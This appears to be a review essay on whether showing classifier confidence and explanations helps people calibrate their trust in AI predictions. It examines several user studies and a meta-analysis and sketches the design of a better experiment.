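People who use a classifier every day also need to know which of its predictions to trust. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared the effects of showing people the classifier's confidence and explaining its predictions, using the same 1994 census records as the studies of data scientists. In the first experiment, 72 people predicted whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own answer and the classifier's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Some also saw the classifier's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it would be right on similar people. The researchers measured trust by how often people switched to the classifier's answer, because earlier work suggested that self-reported trust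 did not reliably predict behaviour.

Without confidence scores, people switched to the classifier's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even when they couldn't see the classifier's answer before choosing whether to let it decide.

In the second experiment, nine new people saw SHAP charts of each prediction instead of confidence scores. They switched about as often as people who saw neither, and how often they switched did not vary with the classifier's confidence. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the charts didn't help. The charts did contain the classifier's confidence, since bars that nearly cancel out mean an uncertain prediction, but readers had to add up the bars to see it. Someone reading quickly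 would just check whether the largest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which looks like a sensible reason for predicting a high income whether the classifier is 55% or 95% sure, so checking it wouldn't help them decide which predictions to trust.

Neither kind of help made the final decisions significantly more accurate. In the first experiment, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the classifier 75%, and people did worse than the classifier at every level of its confidence. Even those who distrusted it at the right times therefore had no more accurate judgment of their own to use instead. Calibrated trust improves decisions only if the person has information that the classifier lacks. For example, if a classifier is right on 55% of its uncertain cases and a person on 52%, overruling it in those cases lowers accuracy by three percentage points on average.

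Confidence scores may not help in every setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

Explanations were more successful in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which used examples instead of feature scores. The researchers asked 33 staff at an American national laboratory whether to follow a classifier that identified leaves. In each round, the classifier was right on 20 of 27 leaves. The explanations showed similar leaves from the training data, labelled by species, as either photographs or rose charts (circular charts of the leaf measurements the classifier used). The researchers arranged these examples in a grid, a tree or a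 network.

Trust counted as appropriate when people followed a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Every type of explanation increased appropriate trust and people's confidence in their decisions. With photographs, almost all decisions were good, so the extra confidence was justified.

People rated the grid as the easiest layout to understand, but when it showed rose charts, they made fewer good decisions than they did with the tree. They also both overtrusted and undertrusted the classifier. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure appropriate trust instead of counting any increase in trust as an improvement.

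The photographs may have helped for a reason unrelated to the classifier. Someone with a page of labelled leaves can identify the new leaf by comparing it with them. The rose charts matched the classifier's features more closely but helped much less. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a way to check an answer helps people, but weaker evidence that explaining how the classifier reached it does.

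### How far people understand what they think they understand

People often say they trust a model because they understand it, but they may overestimate how well they understand it. He and colleagues suspected this illusion of explanatory depth in their loan experiment. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, found that people rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for the illusion in people who read explanations of a classifier.

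Participants studied a classifier that predicted whether borrowers would default. It combined 100 decision trees, used seven features and was 83% accurate. Participants explored a spreadsheet of loan requests, with each cell shaded by its SHAP score, and could enter an imaginary borrower to see the prediction. They then wrote down how the classifier worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

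| Stage | 107 people online | 40 people with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | (no such stage) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Explanations raised the online group's ratings, and the group stayed confident until they saw their marks. Their ratings then fell below their level before the explanations. The supervised group spent much longer on each task and began to doubt their understanding as soon as they had to write it down.

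The drop does not prove that the earlier ratings were far too high. A rating of 4 meant that people thought they knew which features mattered more than others, while most test questions asked them to place a borrower's risk within a 20-point range, so someone could honestly give that rating and still fail those questions. A poor mark might also make people underrate what they know. Because everyone saw the explanations before the test, the study cannot show how much people learned from them. Still, people's ratings had not fallen just after the test, even though they had barely beaten guessing, so taking it did not make them realize how badly they had done.

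Harris, Capiola and colleagues found a smaller mismatch in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025). They asked 130 people to correct a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each round the model made five mistakes, all marked as low confidence. One group saw it misclassify cats and dogs, while the other saw it misclassify animals such as squirrels, which it had never learned to classify.

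The group that saw unfamiliar animals felt they understood the model better (3.18 against 2.85 out of 5), probably because its mistakes had an obvious cause. They were no more willing to rely on it, and they corrected slightly fewer mistakes (4.25 against 4.57 out of 5), though the researchers warn that this small difference may be spurious. In written comments from both groups, some participants thought the model was reliable because it always marked its mistakes, while others thought it was unreliable because it made any.

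People can judge their own accuracy better when the question is specific. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, each of which was right or wrong. They were more often right when they were more confident (a correlation of 0.48). Explanations did not make them more confident. Ratings of how well someone understands or trusts a model have no such clear standard to be checked against.

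### Why a correlation with trust says nothing about calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*. The average correlation between explainability and trust was positive but small, at 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation can't show whether people placed the extra trust in systems that deserved it.

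As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all classifiers are sound, and people give every classifier a trust score of 50 out of 100 when they see no explanations. The table lists four possible results of adding explanations.

| Trust in sound classifiers | Trust in flawed classifiers | Change in average trust | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | +10 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | +10 | 0 |
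| 50 | 70 | +10 | −20 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

The first three results would all appear as a positive link between explanations and trust, though only the first is an improvement. The last is the best of the four, but it would appear as no link. Adding more studies makes the estimate of the average change in trust more precise but does not show how much more people trust good systems than bad ones. To show that, each study would have to record how reliable its systems were and report trust in good and bad ones separately.

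Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, which adds to the problem. If the same person rates how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, a generally favourable impression will raise both ratings, so the two will correlate even if explanations don't affect trust.

### What a decisive study would measure

The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on hidden spurious signals came closest to settling whether stated confidence matches decisions and reliability, but its participants only rated how willing they were to recommend deployment and had nothing at stake. A better study would need the following parts.

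| Part | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Sound and flawed classifiers with equal test accuracy | To separate better judgement from general trust or suspicion |
| Several kinds of flaw, from obvious to plausible | Because success with snow may not carry over to a patient's age |
| Random assignment to a depth of inspection, from accuracy figures to free querying and internals | Because people who choose to look deeper may already be more suspicious |
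| A group that takes a second look without new information | To measure the effect of simply asking again |
| Stated confidence as a probability that the classifier is sound | Because a probability, unlike a trust rating, can be checked |
| A decision to deploy or reject, with money at stake | To see whether people act on what they say |
| Each classifier's accuracy on data from real use | To establish which decisions were right |

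The payments could follow the earlier example, in which deploying a classifier is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of being sound. Participants would earn $1 for deploying a sound classifier, lose $3 for deploying a flawed one, and earn nothing for rejecting either. If participants know that 70% of the classifiers are sound, someone who deploys them all would lose an average of 20 cents on each.

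Researchers could then check stated confidence against both decisions and reliability. A person who puts the chance of soundness at 60% and deploys anyway is not acting on the stated figure. Someone who says 80% and refuses to deploy may just dislike losses, so a better test is whether people deploy more often as their stated confidence rises. For reliability, about 80% of the classifiers that people rate at 80% should turn out to be sound. Researchers could reward honest answers by reducing pay in proportion to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for sound, 0 for flawed). For a flawed classifier, the penalty is 0.81 for someone who said 90% and 0.36 for someone who said 60%. Half of the participants should decide without first stating a probability, in case stating one changes the decision.

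Such a study would have to be much larger than the husky experiment, which had 27 participants. If each person judges one classifier, either sound or flawed, at one of four depths of inspection, the study needs eight groups. Detecting a 20-point difference in discrimination between two depths would take about 160 people per group, or nearly 1,300 in total, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 10-point difference would take about 5,000 people in total.

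The participants should also include people who make such decisions at work. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI system. Engineers and auditors are harder to recruit in the thousands, but each could judge several classifiers, as long as nobody learns the results until the end.
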